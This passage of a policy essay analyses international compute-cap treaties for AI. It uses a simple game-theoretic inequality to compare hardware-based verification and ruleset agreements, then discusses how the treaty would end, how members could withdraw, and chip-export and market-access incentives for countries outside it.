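In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a simpler way to compare treaties. The guarantees would come from tamper-resistant processors attached to AI chips. Under a verification agreement, the processors would only prove what the chips were doing, while under a ruleset agreement they would also block prohibited training.

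The question is how much a state would gain by being the first to break the agreement. Let keeping the treaty be worth 1 to each of two states, and let winning an AI race be worth *U*. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, the treaty holds as long as:

*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1

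Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *U* and 10 percent for *d*. With these values, a state would need at least a 74 percent chance of winning to gain by defecting. The table applies their inequality to other values and shows how high the defector's chance of winning can go before the treaty fails.

| Value of winning | 10% risk of catastrophe | 30% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 93% | always holds | always holds |
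| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | always holds |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | 100% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

When the limit is below 50 percent, a treaty between equals fails even with instant detection, because each side would rather take its chances in an even race. The paper mistakenly prints 1/*U* as the level of risk at which a treaty always holds, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. For a prize of 1.5, that is 33 percent instead of 67.

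A verification agreement could hold where a ruleset agreement fails, even though no state can simply decide to ignore a ruleset. If one state secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, its rival's chips would still be bound by them, and the rival might need a long time to unlock them. Under a verification agreement, the rival could abandon the limits as soon as it detected the breach, so the cheater would gain little by going first. If the first defector's chance of winning were 60 percent under verification and 80 percent under a broken ruleset, defecting would be worth 0.81 and 1.08 respectively, and only the verification agreement would hold.

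These percentages are illustrative, and a ruleset that nobody could break would be better. The argument also assumes that the breach takes long enough for a response to matter. Aarne and Petrie think verification would become unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. Plan A's growing stock of compute would make this more plausible, because a breakout could succeed much faster.

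Unrestricted chips also make a collapse of the treaty more dangerous, and Aarne and Petrie point out that this could strengthen the treaty by frightening both sides. It would strengthen the treaty only if the defector's chance of winning didn't rise too much. Suppose that more chips raised the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 30 percent and the defector's chance of winning from 60 to 90 percent. Defecting would then be worth 0.95 instead of 0.81. The treaty would survive, but with much less room for error.

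The model's most doubtful assumption is that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. If each state valued defeat at 0.5, the 74 percent limit would fall to 61 percent. That still leaves some room for a verification agreement, but only if detection is quick.

Secure hardware isn't ready, but the argument applies to any verification method that is fast enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Until then, they would use on-site inspectors and require members to switch off any chips that nobody could monitor properly.

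### How a treaty ends

A government may refuse to join a treaty that it can never leave, particularly if it expects great benefits from AI. Finke looked at comparable treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies what must be achieved for it to end. These treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can withdraw.

Finke recommends that the treaty first run for five years, while a new organisation works out conditions for raising the compute cap. The conditions would have to deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

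Good conditions for lifting the cap are hard to write. Governments could wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but that would be weak evidence that more capable models are safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose. A panel of experts could make a better judgement, but a government might resent having to accept it. Finke prefers to restrict training first and settle the conditions later, when researchers know more about how to make AI safe.

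Finke notes that with a fixed end date, developers who expected the treaty to lapse could use its last years to prepare for a race. If they prepared by buying chips, the treaty would become most fragile just as governments were deciding whether to renew it. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by having no end date, but that probably makes joining harder.

The two proposals also treat withdrawal differently. Finke would let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, less than most treaties require. A country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to train at the cap, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The short notice is meant to let members respond before that country overtakes them. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

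Scher and colleagues would require a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. This would take away most of what the state could gain by leaving, but only if the other members could make it comply. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

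The length of the notice period may matter less than it appears. If one member gives notice that it is leaving, a rival with similar chips can give notice the next day, and both will be free to train at almost the same time. A state that wants a head start will cheat in secret instead of giving notice.

### Refusing to trade with outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues already contains part of a market-access clause. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the treaty. If that weren't enough, they could stop outsiders from renting chips in members' data centres or using members' AI models over the internet. A full clause, modelled on the Montreal Protocol, would add a ban on buying AI services from companies based in non-member countries.

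Restricting chips is a good way to apply pressure because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. A handful of governments could therefore deny chips to almost everyone else, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed many members before its restrictions were very effective. Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty alongside China, but Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

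A simple calculation, again original, shows which countries would join. Let *A* be the value to a country of the AI chips and services that members supply, and *h* the share of that value it could replace if they cut it off. Let *g* be what it would gain by training above the cap and *i* the cost to it of inspections. The country does better by joining if:

*h* < 1 − (*g* + *i*)/*A*

Suppose *A* is 10 and *i* is 1. A country that would gain only 1 from unrestricted training joins unless it can replace at least 80 percent of what members supply. Most countries have no frontier AI company and no advanced chip factory, so they would probably join. A country that would gain 6 from unrestricted training stays out if it can replace as little as 30 percent.

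This clause mostly gets weaker as capability accumulates. A country can keep using chips it has already bought for several years, and it can use released weights to replace some of the models that members refuse to provide. Both raise *h*. Access to members' services also becomes more valuable as AI becomes more useful, but if *g* and *i* rise in the same proportion as *A*, the point at which a country joins doesn't change. The clause would probably bring in more countries now than after a few more years of stockpiling and releases.

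Cutting off a country's chip supply would also take time to have an effect. If the supply of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a country outside the treaty that could buy no more chips would, after one year, have 40 percent of the compute it could otherwise have had, and 16 percent after two. It would fall behind more slowly if the treaty also limited chip production, as it should to prevent a breakout. Members can cut off access to cloud services and models at once, so doing that is a better immediate penalty.

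Members would have a security reason to refuse chips to an outsider, because the chips could help it build something that endangered them. This makes the threat to withhold chips more believable than Plan A's threat of mutual destruction. Members' companies would still lose sales, and Forethought notes that Nvidia has successfully lobbied against American export controls. Refusing to buy an outsider's AI services is harder to justify on security grounds if the services run on models that existed before the treaty. Such a boycott would hurt companies that need foreign customers, but a military programme doesn't need them.

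China is the hardest case. It has its own chip industry, and the United States already restricts its access to the best American chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little. Offering to lift the restrictions would be a much stronger incentive. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

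In Aarne and Petrie's model, a small concession can be enough to secure agreement. With their suggested values, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning the race would expect a payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from an equal treaty. China could make up the difference by accepting terms that left the United States slightly ahead. The United States could rent China computing power in monitored data centres instead of selling it chips, and end the arrangement if China left the treaty. The US chip restrictions of November 2026 moved away from this approach.
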